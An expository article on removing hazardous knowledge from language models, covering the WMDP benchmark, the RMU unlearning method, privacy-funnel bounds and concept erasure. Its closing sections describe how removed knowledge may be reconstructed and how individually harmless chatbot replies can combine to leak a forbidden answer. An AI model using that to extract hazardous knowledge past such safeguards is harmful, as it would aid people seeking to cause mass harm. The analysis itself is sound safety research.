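# The privacy-utility tradeoff and the removal of hazardous knowledge from language models

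## Removing dangerous knowledge as a problem of leakage and usefulness

The privacy-utility tradeoff is the conflict between releasing useful information and hiding a secret that correlates with it. A hospital that publishes its patients' ages and weights for research also helps a stranger guess which of them have diabetes. If the hospital blurs the data to prevent this, the data become less useful for research. Information theorists have worked on similar problems since the 1980s.

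Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, raise a similar problem. They learn from vast collections of text, and some of what they learn is hazardous knowledge, meaning knowledge that would materially help someone cause serious harm, such as making a biological weapon. Developers would like to remove it and keep the benign knowledge, which is whatever legitimate users want from the model. But the two overlap, because people who treat a disease need many of the same facts as people who would spread it. One would therefore expect removing hazardous knowledge to make a model less useful. In 2024, a well-known experiment seemed to remove it with almost no loss of usefulness.

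### A removal that looked nearly free

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test of hazardous knowledge and a method for making a model fail it. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) test has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry (the first release had 4,157). Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%. Because publishing truly dangerous questions would itself be hazardous, the experts who wrote the test asked about precursors to the hazardous knowledge, neighbouring topics and components of it, and removed any question that a reviewer flagged as sensitive.

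WMDP is thus a proxy, and Li and colleagues draw conclusions mainly from low scores. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, while a model with a high score may still be unable to assemble the facts into a working plan. Their one check on the proxy used the 122 discarded questions on biology. Zephyr-7B, a small model, scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after knowledge removal. This is decent evidence that WMDP tracks more sensitive facts of the same kind, but much weaker evidence about what a low-scoring model could do for a determined person, since all the questions were multiple-choice.

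To measure how much general knowledge the model lost in the removal, the team used a test called MMLU. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the test, which has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Random guessing would again score 25%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score about 89.8%, while online workers without special training scored 34.5%.

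The removal method is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). The table gives the scores Li and colleagues reported for Yi-34B, an open model from 2023 that newer ones have long since overtaken.

| Test (percent correct) | Before RMU | After RMU |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 75.3 | 30.7 |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | 49.7 | 29.0 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 72.6 | 70.6 |
| MMLU, college biology | 88.9 | 84.0 |
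| MMLU, virology | 57.2 | 22.3 |
| MMLU, computer security | 84.0 | 46.0 |

In the first three rows, scores on hazardous biology fell nearly to chance, while scores on general knowledge fell two points. This is puzzling if the two kinds of knowledge overlap, because removing the hazardous knowledge should then have lowered the general scores more.

The last two rows give part of the answer. Virology dropped below chance and computer security lost 38 points, but these losses barely change an average over 57 subjects. If every subject counted equally, they would together lower the overall score by about 1.3 points, which is most of the drop that Li and colleagues measured. So the removal did reduce performance, mostly in the subjects closest to the target. Li and colleagues acknowledged this, writing that RMU "unlearns too much".

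Still, that leaves much unexplained. College biology lost only five points, and the loss of general ability depended heavily on the method. On Zephyr-7B, an older technique called SCRUB cut the WMDP biology score from 63.7% to only 43.8% and lowered MMLU by seven points, while RMU cut the biology score to 31.2% and lowered MMLU by one. SCRUB was designed for image classifiers, so the comparison may favor RMU. Since a better method reduced the MMLU loss from seven points to one, not all of the loss can be unavoidable, though some of it may be. Li and colleagues did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities.

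### How RMU works, and two alternatives

RMU is a form of unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge. Most unlearning methods that use further training share a template, which Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) write as a weighted sum in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*. One term rewards forgetting on text called the forget set. Another penalises damage on a retain set, which represents the knowledge to be kept. Researchers often add an adjacent set, which covers the kept knowledge closest to what they are removing, to check for the kind of damage seen in virology.

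RMU's version of the template acts on the inside of the network. A language model processes text in layers. Each layer turns every token (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers, its activations, and the later layers work from those numbers. RMU picks one fairly early layer and draws a random direction u, which then stays fixed. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model for comparison and trains the other copy to make two quantities small:

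forget loss = average over tokens of forget text of ‖new activations − c·u‖²

retain loss = average over tokens of retain text of ‖new activations − original activations‖²

The total loss is the forget loss plus α times the retain loss, where α sets how strongly the retain text is protected. The constant c sets the target size of the activations along u. Training changes only the chosen layer and the two before it. Afterward, hazardous text produces large activations in a meaningless direction at the chosen layer, which are of little use to later layers, while the layer processes ordinary text much as before.

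An earlier version of the method, called CUT, steered the activations towards a direction meant to represent a novice's ignorance of the subject. Further tests showed that the effect came from the size of the activations and that the direction hardly mattered, so RMU uses a random direction u. Neither loss deletes facts, and *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) classifies RMU as suppression rather than removal.

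The choice of retain text partly explains the damage to virology. Li and colleagues had collected a retain set of harmless biology papers, but found that RMU worked better with text quite unlike the forget set, because similar text tended to restore the knowledge that had just been removed. They used general Wikipedia articles instead, so the training did not specifically protect the model's knowledge of introductory virology.

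Developers can also act before or during training. Data filtering leaves the chosen material out of the training text so that the model never learns it. Li and colleagues objected that a user who can train the finished model further may teach it the omitted material.

Gradient routing trains the model on dangerous material but lets that material update only designated parameters, which the developer can later switch off. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) applies a variant to a small model, where biology articles update only one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in each block.

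### Measuring a leak in bits

Privacy theory uses three quantities from information theory to measure how much an outsider could learn from a model. This is broader than what test scores measure, since they record only the model's answers.

Suppose that the secret S is the right answer to a question with four options, all equally likely as far as the outsider knows. Entropy measures this uncertainty:

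H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

With four options at probability ¼ each, H(S) is 2 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions it would take to pin the answer down. The outsider then studies the released object Y, which is whatever an outsider can examine: the model's answers if the developer offers only a chat service, or the weights if the developer publishes them. Say that this rules out two of the options and leaves the other two equally likely. The remaining uncertainty is the conditional entropy H(S|Y), here 1 bit. The difference is the mutual information:

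I(S;Y) = H(S) − H(S|Y) = 2 − 1 = 1 bit

This is the leakage, and it raises the outsider's chance of guessing right from 25% to 50%. Utility is measured the same way, with the benign knowledge U that a legitimate user wants in place of the secret, so I(U;Y) is how much that user learns about U from the released object Y.

*Privacy-aware Distributed Hypothesis Testing* (2018) surveys privacy measures and calls mutual information perhaps the most common one in information-theoretic work. It notes that mutual information is zero exactly when the two variables, here the secret and the release, are statistically independent. An outsider then learns nothing about the secret by examining the release, and removal that achieves this is called perfect erasure.

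A chance-level score on WMDP is a much weaker condition than perfect erasure. A model that always picks a wrong option scores 0%, worse than guessing, but anyone who knows this can rule out one option per question, so the leakage is 2 − log₂ 3, or about 0.4 bits per question. The score also reflects only one way of asking, while mutual information covers every inference that anyone could draw from Y with unlimited time and computing power. This makes it a demanding standard, perhaps too demanding, as some critics hold.

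### Fitting a language model into the privacy problem

*From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel* (Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues, 2014) gives the standard modern form of the problem. A user has private data and correlated data that they are willing to share. They pass the shareable data through a randomised mapping and give the result to an analyst, who provides a service in return. The analyst may also try to infer the private data.

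For a language model, the secret is the hazardous knowledge S and the shareable data is the benign knowledge U. Scientific facts are settled, but they can be treated as random variables because the outsider is uncertain about them before consulting the model, just as a face-down card is random to the players. The mapping is everything the developer does between collecting text and releasing a model, including filtering, training and unlearning, and its output is Y.

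The observer deserves the most attention because it sets privacy apart from ordinary secrecy. A cipher protects a message from eavesdroppers by giving the intended receiver a key, whereas in the privacy problem the concern is the intended receiver. *Utility-Privacy Tradeoff in Databases* (Sankar, Rajagopalan and Poor, 2011) notes that "every user is (potentially) also an adversary." The same holds for a public chatbot, which gives a vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner the same answer to the same question. The problem would be easier if the developer could tell them apart. Li and colleagues suggest a similar approach, in which the public gets the unlearned model and approved researchers get the original.

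The framework fits unlearning imperfectly. Makhdoumi and colleagues assume that the mapping's only input is the shareable data, so anything Y reveals about the secret must come through U. A perfect data filter would meet that assumption, because the model would train only on benign text and could leak only what that text gives away. Unlearning starts from a model already trained on everything, so the model can leak both what the benign facts imply and whatever the unlearning failed to remove.

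### Overlap in the subject and overlap in the network

The overlap between benign and hazardous knowledge is usually called "entanglement", a term that covers two situations with different remedies. In the first, knowledge-level entanglement, the overlap is in the subject itself. For example, if a public-health worker asks a model how a vaccine protects people, a full answer may touch on how the virus causes disease, and someone with bad intentions might learn something from it. A textbook or lecture with the same content would reveal just as much. No training method can give the worker the full answer while preventing an attacker from drawing harmful inferences from it.

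The worker might also ask at what ages children should receive the vaccine. The answer would not help an attacker, but unlearning may still remove it because the network uses some of the same internal structure for vaccination schedules and dangerous virology. Wybitul and colleagues define this model-level entanglement as the degree to which two domains share representations, processing pathways, parameters or other structure inside the network. It can differ between two models that know the same facts, and a developer may be able to reduce it.

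The score alone doesn't show which kind of loss caused Yi-34B's 35-point fall in virology. But Li and colleagues describe the lost material as introductory, and their training gave the model no reason to keep it, so most of the damage probably came from the network and the method. The fall therefore shouldn't be read as a measure of the loss that biology itself makes unavoidable. The theory of the privacy funnel concerns that unavoidable loss, which would remain even if the engineering were perfect.

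### From coded messages to the privacy funnel

The theory began with a communication problem in Yamamoto's *A source coding problem for sources with additional outputs to keep secret* (1983). A source has two correlated outputs. The sender must transmit one to a receiver within a set tolerance for error and keep the other as secret as possible from that receiver. Yamamoto measured secrecy by equivocation, an older name for conditional entropy, and asked how much of it the sender could preserve at each level of error. *Lossless Secure Source Coding* (2015) gives the example of a bank that sells some of its data to a company but may not legally reveal much about the underlying database.

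Sankar and colleagues applied the idea to databases and named Yamamoto's paper as their prime motivation. In their example, a medical table has public columns, such as gender and weight, and private ones, such as cancer and income. The owner alters some public entries so that they predict the private ones less well. Writing "M" in every gender field would protect privacy but make the column worthless, so the aim is to find how much accuracy the table can keep at each level of privacy. Differential privacy, the best-known formal guarantee, limits how well anyone can tell whether a given person's record is in the data. Sankar and colleagues did not adopt it because, in many health databases, everyone already knows who the members are and the sensitive part is the diagnosis.

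*Privacy Against Statistical Inference* (du Pin Calmon and Fawaz, 2012) then measured leakage by how much releasing Y improves an adversary's best guess about a secret S. The adversary assigns a probability to each possible value of S and receives a penalty of −log q, where q is the probability assigned to the true value. The smallest average penalty is H(S) before the release and H(S|Y) after it. The adversary's gain is the difference, which is the mutual information I(S;Y).

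Makhdoumi and colleagues applied the same penalty to the useful data, and both sides of the tradeoff came out in bits. In the notation used for models above, the result is the privacy funnel:

minimise I(S;Y) over all release mechanisms for which I(U;Y) ≥ R

The problem is to find the least leakage that any mechanism can achieve when the release must keep a fixed amount of usefulness R. Makhdoumi and colleagues also showed that for any bounded penalty, including ones quite unlike the logarithmic one, the adversary's gain is at most a constant times the square root of the mutual information I(S;Y). This supports using mutual information to measure leakage, because a mechanism that keeps it low limits a wide class of attacks at once.

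The privacy funnel is hard to solve because the problem is not convex, so a search can settle on a mechanism that no small change improves and still miss the best one. The algorithm proposed with the funnel starts by releasing the data unaltered. It then merges output values two at a time, always choosing the merge that cuts leakage most while keeping usefulness at or above the required level R. It was tested on United States census data, where the joint statistics of the secret and useful columns are available, but no one has such statistics for the contents of a language model. Asoodeh, Diaz and colleagues (2015), in *Information Extraction Under Privacy Constraints*, studied the reverse problem of maximizing usefulness at a permitted level of leakage.

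The funnel gives a lower bound that depends only on how the secret and the useful data correlate, and under the funnel's assumptions no mechanism can get below it. People disagree about what this bound means for a language model. Some hold that where benign facts reveal hazardous ones, removing the hazardous facts must also remove some of the benign ones. Others think this loss can be made small, because most of the damage seen so far comes from the way networks store knowledge and better training can prevent it. Critics of the whole approach reply that mutual information is the wrong measure, since it gives a bit about some harmless detail the same weight as a bit that supplies the last detail needed to build a weapon.

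## What the privacy theorems prove about unavoidable loss

The lower bound on leakage in the privacy funnel has a short proof, which also makes clear what the bound does not cover. The usual version measures usefulness on X, which stands for all the data that the developer holds and may include the secret itself. Calmon, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2017), in *Principal Inertia Components and Applications*, define the least possible leakage at a required usefulness t as

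G(t) = minimum of I(S;Y) over all release mechanisms for which I(X;Y) ≥ t

A mechanism may use randomness, but it has no input other than X. A developer who needs no usefulness can release nothing and leak nothing, while a developer who must release X in full leaks I(X;S). Between these ends, Calmon and colleagues prove that

max(0, t − H(X|S)) ≤ G(t) ≤ t · I(X;S) / H(X)

where H(X|S) is the uncertainty about the data that remains for someone who knows the secret.

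### A floor and a ceiling

To prove the lower limit, count the information that Y carries about X and S together. The chain rule of information theory allows the count to start from either variable, and the totals must agree:

I(X;Y) + I(S;Y|X) = I(S;Y) + I(X;Y|S)

The term I(S;Y|X) is what the release adds about the secret for someone who already knows X. It is zero, because the mechanism works from X alone. Rearranging gives

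I(S;Y) = I(X;Y) − I(X;Y|S)

The requirement makes I(X;Y) at least t. I(X;Y|S) can't exceed H(X|S), because observing Y can't remove more uncertainty about X than remains once S is known. So the leakage is at least t − H(X|S).

The upper limit comes from a mechanism in which the developer releases X in full with probability t/H(X) and otherwise releases a blank. On average the user learns t bits about X, and an outsider learns the same fraction, t/H(X), of I(X;S). Since this mechanism is always available, the least possible leakage, G(t), can't be higher than what it leaks. Other mechanisms may leak less or much more, so the limit applies only to the best one. Calmon and colleagues also show that G(t) is convex, which means that each further bit of usefulness adds at least as much leakage as the one before.

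Both limits can be reached exactly. Suppose the secret S is the answer to a four-option question (2 bits) and W is 8 bits of unrelated knowledge, so the developer's data X = (S, W) contain 10 bits. Releasing W alone gives 8 bits of usefulness and leaks nothing. To reach 9 bits, the developer can always release W and add S half the time, which leaks 1 bit, exactly the lower limit. Releasing all of X 90% of the time would also give 9 bits of usefulness but would leak 1.8 bits.

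At the opposite extreme, X is a function of S, as when S is a dangerous document and X is a summary of it. Every bit a reader learns about the summary is also a bit about the document, so G(t) = t however clever the developer's method is. The two limits are equal in this case because H(X|S) = 0 and I(X;S) = H(X).

In the first example, perfect erasure lowers the usefulness from 10 bits to 8, but the 2 lost bits are the secret itself, and all of W is preserved. Because X includes S, the measure counts hazardous knowledge as useful, so removing it registers as a loss. This bound alone therefore doesn't show that anything benign must be lost.

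### The loss of benign knowledge

To find the benign loss, usefulness has to be measured on the benign knowledge U alone. The derivation takes one line:

I(U;Y) ≤ I(U,S;Y) = I(S;Y) + I(U;Y|S) ≤ I(S;Y) + H(U|S)

The first step holds because a release can't carry less information about U and S together than about U alone. The second is the chain rule again, and the third holds because a person who knows S has only H(U|S) bits left to learn about U. If the release leaks at most ε bits about the secret, it therefore keeps at most H(U|S) + ε bits of benign knowledge. Since H(U|S) = H(U) − I(U;S), this means that

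benign knowledge lost ≥ I(U;S) − ε

*On the Privacy-Utility Trade-off With and Without Direct Access* (Zamani, Oechtering and Skoglund, 2022) states this inequality and studies when a mechanism can reach the bound. The proof assumes nothing about how the developer made Y, so the inequality applies to unlearned models as well as filtered ones.

Suppose H(U) = 10 bits and I(U;S) = 1.5 bits, so the benign knowledge U reveals 1.5 bits about the secret S. Under perfect erasure, where ε = 0, the developer can keep at most 8.5 bits of U and loses at least 1.5. If the developer tolerates a leak of half a bit (ε = 0.5), they can keep at most 9 bits and lose at least 1. At ε = 1.5, the inequality no longer forces any loss, because releasing all of U leaks exactly 1.5 bits.

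This is an impossibility result, so no advance in training can get around it. But it doesn't determine the size of I(U;S) in virology or any other subject, and the unavoidable loss is zero if the benign knowledge is independent of the secret. I(U;S) also can't exceed H(S), so this inequality can't imply a large loss when the secret is small, no matter how much benign knowledge there is.

Half a bit is also a larger allowance than it sounds. Makhdoumi and colleagues' square-root limit on an adversary's gain is 2√2 · L · √I(S;Y), where penalties are at most L in size and the leakage I(S;Y) is in natural units (one bit is about 0.69 of them). For a penalty between 0 and 1, such as the chance of a wrong guess, a leak of half a bit gives a bound of about 1.7, which guarantees nothing because the gain can't exceed 1. A leak of 0.01 bits still gives a bound of 0.24. A developer who relies on this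 guarantee has to keep the leakage very small, and in that range the benign loss is close to the full I(U;S).

Sometimes a developer can reach the bound exactly. Let U be the roll of a fair die, and let the secret S be whether the roll is odd or even. The developer announces only whether the roll is in {1, 2}, {3, 4} or {5, 6}. Each pair has one odd and one even number, so odd and even remain equally likely after the announcement. The announcement conveys log₂ 3, or about 1.58, of the 2.58 bits in the roll. The loss is exactly 1 bit, which equals I(U;S).

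Zamani and colleagues prove that this works whenever the benign knowledge determines the secret, as a roll determines its own parity. Their companion paper, *Bounds for Privacy-Utility Trade-off with Non-zero Leakage* (2022), shows how to use a leakage allowance of ε by making a release with no leakage, then adding the secret itself with probability ε/H(S). If the developer in the die example accepts half a bit of leakage, announcing the parity half the time raises the benign knowledge kept by half a bit. Each added bit of leakage then preserves one more bit of benign knowledge, as the inequality permits.

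### Harmless facts that combine

Facts that reveal nothing about a secret separately can determine it together. Let U₁ and U₂ be independent fair bits, and let the secret S be their XOR, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Someone who learns only one bit still has no idea whether the other matches it, so I(S;U₁) = I(S;U₂) = 0, but someone who learns both can compute S.

For the pair U = (U₁, U₂), H(U) is 2 bits and I(U;S) is 1 bit, so at most 1 bit can survive perfect erasure. The developer reaches this limit by releasing either bit and withholding the other. The theorem determines how much information the developer must remove but not which part, so the developer can keep whichever bit matters more to legitimate users.

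The trouble starts when nobody makes the choice for the whole collection. The chain rule for two releases is

I(S;Y₁,Y₂) = I(S;Y₁) + I(S;Y₂|Y₁)

and the last term can be large even if Y₂ reveals nothing by itself. A data filter that judges each document separately would pass a paper containing U₁ and another containing U₂. The same weakness affects a chatbot whose developer checks its answers one at a time. Two companies could also release one bit each, with neither company's model leaking anything on its own.

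Calmon and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that the developer releases data once and that the outsider knows nothing else relevant. If the outsider has background knowledge B, the same proof, conditioned on B throughout, gives a minimum loss of I(U;S|B) − ε. Suppose U₁ is in every textbook. Then I(U₂;S|U₁) is 1 bit, and under perfect erasure the developer can reveal nothing about U₂, even though U₂ was safe to reveal before the textbooks appeared. The unavoidable loss therefore depends on what outsiders already know, so a developer can't calculate it from the model's training data alone.

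### When the bound is out of reach

The inequality gives a minimum loss, and the real loss may be larger. Let S be a fair bit and let U be a copy of it that is wrong one time in ten. Knowing S leaves H(U|S) = 0.469 bits of uncertainty about U, so the inequality would allow a perfect eraser to keep 0.469 bits.

A developer who sees only U can keep nothing. Whatever the mechanism, the chance of a given release y depends on the secret as follows:

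P(y | S=0) = 0.9 · P(y | U=0) + 0.1 · P(y | U=1)

P(y | S=1) = 0.1 · P(y | U=0) + 0.9 · P(y | U=1)

With zero leakage, these two must be equal. They differ by 0.8 times the difference between P(y | U=0) and P(y | U=1), so those two probabilities must also be equal. The release then has the same distribution whatever U is, and a user learns nothing about U from it. Asoodeh and Calmon (2020), in *Bottleneck Problems*, note that in general a mechanism that works from the data alone can combine zero leakage with some usefulness only if the data have more than two possible values.

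A developer who sees both U and S can do better by releasing one of three symbols: 0, 1 or a blank. If the copy is wrong, the developer releases U. If the copy is right, the developer releases U with probability 1/9 and a blank otherwise. The table gives the probability of each combination.

| Secret and copy | Release 0 | Release 1 | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| S = 0, U = 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.40 |
| S = 0, U = 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
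| S = 1, U = 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| S = 1, U = 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

For either value of S, the rows add up to 0.05, 0.05 and 0.40, so the release is independent of the secret. A user sees a 0 or a 1 a fifth of the time and then knows U for certain. When they see a blank, U is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. The release therefore keeps 0.2 bits of information about U. The mechanism withholds correct copies often enough that half of the copies it releases are wrong.

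Zamani and colleagues prove that no mechanism does better in this example, so 0.269 of the 0.469 bits are out of reach even for a developer who sees everything. An exact version of the inequality accounts for the gap:

I(U;Y) = I(S;Y) + H(U|S) − H(U|S,Y) − I(S;Y|U)

The bound is reached only if the last two terms are both zero. H(U|S,Y) is zero here, because the secret and the release together determine U. But I(S;Y|U) is 0.269 bits, because someone who already knows U can learn something about the secret from whether the developer withheld it. This term is zero in the die example, because anyone who knows the roll already knows its parity.

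Someone who holds only the benign material may therefore have to destroy more of it than someone who also holds the hazardous material. This is a problem in practice, because the hazardous material may be too dangerous to handle. A developer who uses unlearning has at least seen the hazardous text.

The gap matters less for large bodies of knowledge. For a developer who sees both U and S, Zamani and colleagues prove two guarantees at zero leakage. The developer can always keep at least H(U) − H(S) bits, so the loss need never exceed the size of the secret. With H(U) = 10, I(U;S) = 1.5 and a 2-bit secret, the smallest achievable loss is between 1.5 and 2 bits. The developer can also always keep at least

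H(U|S) − log₂(I(U;S) + 1) − 4

bits. The four bits make this useless for tiny examples, but the correction grows only with the logarithm of the overlap. If I(U;S) is 1,000 bits, perfect erasure has to cost at least 1,000 bits of benign knowledge and need not cost more than about 1,014.

A developer who has a thousand independent noisy copies and treats them one at a time keeps 0.2 bits from each, or 200 bits in total. Designing one release for all of them can keep at least 455 bits, close to the limit of 469. Much of the loss in the small example therefore came from erasing a single bit in isolation. These guarantees establish only that a suitable mechanism exists, and they don't provide a way to train a network. They also assume that the developer knows the joint statistics of U and S exactly and can release any symbols.

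### Testing whether perfect erasure can keep anything

For a developer who sees only the data X, there is an exact test of whether perfect erasure can keep anything. It uses the principal inertia components of S and X, which split the dependence between the two variables into separate parts. The first component, λ₁, is the square of the strongest possible correlation between a numerical score f(X), assigned to each value of X, and a score g(S), assigned to each value of S, where both scores have mean 0 and variance 1. Each later component is defined the same way, except that the new scores must be uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The number of components is one less than the number of possible values of S or of X, whichever is smaller.

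All the components can be calculated at once from the joint probabilities, by computing the singular values of the matrix with entries p(s,x)/√(p(s)p(x)). Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches vectors in different directions. The largest here is always 1, and the others are the square roots of the components.

Calmon and colleagues prove that perfect erasure can preserve some information about X if and only if the smallest component is zero or X has more possible values than the secret S. Under either condition, there is a score f(X) that varies with X but averages zero for every value of S. The developer can then release the result of a coin toss that lands heads with probability ½ − c·f(x), where c is small enough to keep this between 0 and 1. The chance of heads is exactly ½ for every value of S, so the result reveals nothing about S, but it is informative about X because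 f varies.

Conversely, suppose a release has zero leakage but still depends on X. Then for some symbol y, the difference between P(y | x) and P(y) varies with x but averages to zero given each value of the secret. Up to scaling, this difference is a score of the required kind, so such a release can exist only if such a score does.

For the noisy copy, the matrix has 0.9 on the diagonal and 0.1 elsewhere. Its singular values are 1 and 0.8, so the only component is 0.8 squared, or 0.64. This component is not zero and U has no more possible values than S, so by the test, a developer who sees only U can keep nothing. The die passes the test because a roll has six possible values and its parity has two.

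The test is easy to pass when the secret is the answer to one question, because almost any real body of data has more possible values than the secret. Passing shows that some information can survive, but not that the information is useful. Calmon and colleagues give an explicit minimum for how much can survive, but they warn that this bound can be loose when X has many values and can shrink towards zero when some values are rare.

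Failing the test can also be misleading. The components of independent pairs multiply, so the smallest component for ten noisy copies is 0.64¹⁰, or about 0.012. Because this isn't zero, perfect erasure from the copies alone still keeps nothing. But Calmon and colleagues prove that the lowest achievable ratio of leakage to usefulness is no larger than the smallest component, so here it is at most about 0.012.

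Suppose the developer releases only whether the ten copies contain an odd or even number of ones. This conveys a full bit about the copies but leaks only about 0.008 bits about the ten secret bits, because the errors in the copies almost completely scramble the parity. Calmon and colleagues compare the effect to hiding a needle in a haystack. Tolerating a tiny leak can therefore allow some usefulness where strict independence allows none, although a user may have little interest in the parity of ten facts.

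The largest component limits what an outsider can guess. Applied to a secret and a release, √λ₁ is the strongest correlation between any score of one and any score of the other. If the secret has m equally likely values, an outsider's chance of guessing it is at most

1/m + √λ₁ · (1 − 1/m)

For a four-option question and a correlation of 0.1, this caps accuracy at 32.5%, however much computing power the outsider has. The converse isn't guaranteed, so a score of 32.5% on a test of hazardous knowledge doesn't show that the correlation is 0.1.

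### Erasing a concept from a model's representations

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (Chowdhury et al., 2025) applies this theory to machine learning. Many applications use a language model to turn each text into a representation, which is a long list of numbers, and then train a smaller model on these representations. A company that screens job applications may want representations that contain no information about the applicant's gender. Concept erasure transforms each representation X into a new one, Z, that hides a concept A, such as gender, and keeps as much of the other information as possible.

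Chowdhury and colleagues show that under perfect erasure

I(X;Z) ≤ H(X|A)

which is the point where the lower limit of Calmon and colleagues leaves zero. They assume that the transformation sees only X and that the representations and the concept each have finitely many possible values, with more for the representations than for the concept. They also assume disjoint supports, which means that no representation can occur in two concept groups. If "he" has one representation and "she" another, for example, each belongs to a single gender.

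When the groups have disjoint supports, a representation X determines its group A, so I(X;A) equals H(A) and the smallest possible loss is the entropy of the concept, which is 1 bit for two equally common groups. As in the first example, the usefulness measure includes all the information in X, so the missing bit is the concept that the developer wanted to remove. The result alone does not show any loss of benign information.

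Their method generalizes the die example. If the groups have the same distribution up to relabelling, it matches the members of each group one-to-one with a common set of outputs. Someone who sees only an output can't tell which group it came from, but someone who also knows the group can recover the original exactly. If the groups have different distributions, the method picks a common output distribution and searches for the random matching that keeps the most information. Finding the best matching is computationally hard, so the method uses a fast approximation.

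Chowdhury and colleagues argue that groups with different distributions can't reach the limit, but their argument holds only for transformations without randomness. Suppose two groups are equally common. One has a single representation, a, and the other has two, b and c, which are equally likely. The developer releases heads for b, tails for c and the result of a fair coin toss for a. Both groups produce heads half the time, so the release hides the group. It also keeps half a bit of information about X, which equals the limit, H(X|A). The general result of Zamani and colleagues covers this case because the data determine the secret. So when the method falls short of the limit on unequal groups, the cause is the method and not the difference between the groups.

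They also describe the funnel's upper line as the least leakage possible once a developer accepts some leakage. This is too pessimistic, because the line shows only how much the lottery leaks, and a better mechanism can leak less.

Chowdhury and colleagues first experimented on artificial three-dimensional points, for which they could compute the theoretical limits. They trained classifiers to recover the concept and the original point from each erased point. Older methods that protect only against linear classifiers kept much of the information but left the concept recoverable. Nonlinear methods hid the concept better but squeezed the points into a small region where they were hard to tell apart. The new method reached the limit when the groups had equal distributions. When the distributions were unequal, it still hid the concept but kept less information than the limit allows.

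On real text, erasure worked well but was not perfect. Chowdhury and colleagues tested their method on online comments that mention religious groups. They represented each comment as 3,072 numbers from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large model, though they call these GPT-4 representations. Their method left less information about religion than rival methods did, and it kept about as much of the original information as the nonlinear rivals. Predictions of a comment's toxicity from the erased representations depended less on religion and were only slightly less accurate.

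The theorem guarantees zero leakage only when the exact distribution of each group is known, but the experiment used distributions estimated from samples. It also used a trained classifier to measure the remaining leakage, and a stronger classifier might have found more. It is therefore uncertain how close the experiment came to zero leakage.

This method suits religion because each comment comes with a label, but hazardous knowledge is seldom labeled so clearly. A paragraph on how a vaccine works may be compatible with several answers to a dangerous question while making one of them more likely, much as the noisy copy hints at its original. The supports then overlap and the benign text no longer determines the secret, so even a developer who knows every probability may be unable to reach the limit.

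## The view that some loss of usefulness is unavoidable

The privacy theorems don't establish how much benign and hazardous knowledge overlap in any real subject. Some researchers expect the overlap to be large in the subjects where removal matters most. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that this overlap prevents unlearning from being a complete safeguard.

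Much dangerous knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it serves both harmful and beneficial purposes. An engineer needs a detailed description of a software flaw to repair it, but the same description helps an intruder. Barez and colleagues also distinguish capabilities from knowledge. A fact may have a fairly definite place in a network, whereas a capability draws on many facts and skills, so a harmful capability can emerge from harmless parts. In one of their examples, a model that has lost its knowledge of security exploits reconstructs them from basic programming concepts.

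The developer has to decide how much to remove. If they remove only the dangerous facts, the model may work them out again from what remains. If they also remove whatever the dangerous facts follow from, they take away material that students and professionals need. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) gives the example of high-school chemistry. Removing all of it so that the model couldn't work out anything dangerous would probably be too broad.

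A larger version of the XOR example shows that a loss the theorem counts as small can leave many questions unanswered. Take ten pairs of bits in which every pair has the same XOR, and let that shared value be the secret. Anyone who knows both bits of a pair can compute the secret, so perfect erasure has to leave at least one bit of every pair uncertain. A user can therefore get definite answers about at most ten of the twenty bits. Yet the loss can be only 1 bit of information, because the ten missing bits all follow from the ten released ones and the secret.

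Barez and colleagues offer arguments and examples, not measurements, so they don't establish how often dangerous facts can be deduced from harmless ones by many routes. They consider deleting one person's data the most promising use of unlearning, because the developer can identify the training examples concerned. They expect more difficulty with knowledge spread over many documents, and the most with capabilities. Removal could also make a model less safe, since a model that knows nothing about security flaws may fail to recognize them.

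### A limit on what replies may reveal

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) proves theorems about how harmless pieces of information from a chatbot can add up to a harmful answer. Typical safety tests check whether a model has produced a forbidden text. The paper instead considers an observer who wants the answer to a malicious question and updates their beliefs about it after every reply. Such an observer can learn the answer without ever receiving a forbidden text. In an experiment on WMDP questions, replies that seemed acceptable individually still increased another model's confidence in the correct answers.

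Let p(a) be the probability that the observer gives to answer a at the start, and p(a|h) the probability after a series of replies h. The developer declares some answers impermissible, such as any text that contains working malware. The leakage is the average, over the possible replies h, of

Σ p(a|h) · log₂ [p(a|h) / p(a)]

where the sum covers only the impermissible answers. If it covered all answers, the result would be the mutual information between the answer and the replies. The difference matters when a reply convinces the observer of a harmless answer. Mutual information counts this as leakage because the observer has become more certain, but the measure that Glukhov and colleagues use does not.

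An information censorship mechanism alters the model's replies so that leakage never exceeds a limit ε, whatever the observer asks. The limit must hold for every set of starting beliefs the developer specifies, so the developer must anticipate what outsiders already know.

Observers can also ask more than one question. For k replies, each with limit ε, Glukhov and colleagues give the bound

total leakage ≤ kε + dependence between the replies

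The dependence is how much the earlier replies reveal about each new one to someone who already knows the answer to the malicious question. If the dependence is zero, ten replies limited to 0.05 bits each should leak at most 0.5 bits in total. In the XOR example, each bit leaks nothing by itself, so kε is zero. But someone who knows whether the two bits match can compute one from the other, so the dependence is 1 bit, which is the entire leak. Limiting each reply therefore gives little protection in the case that worries Barez and colleagues, unless the developer also controls how the replies relate to one another.

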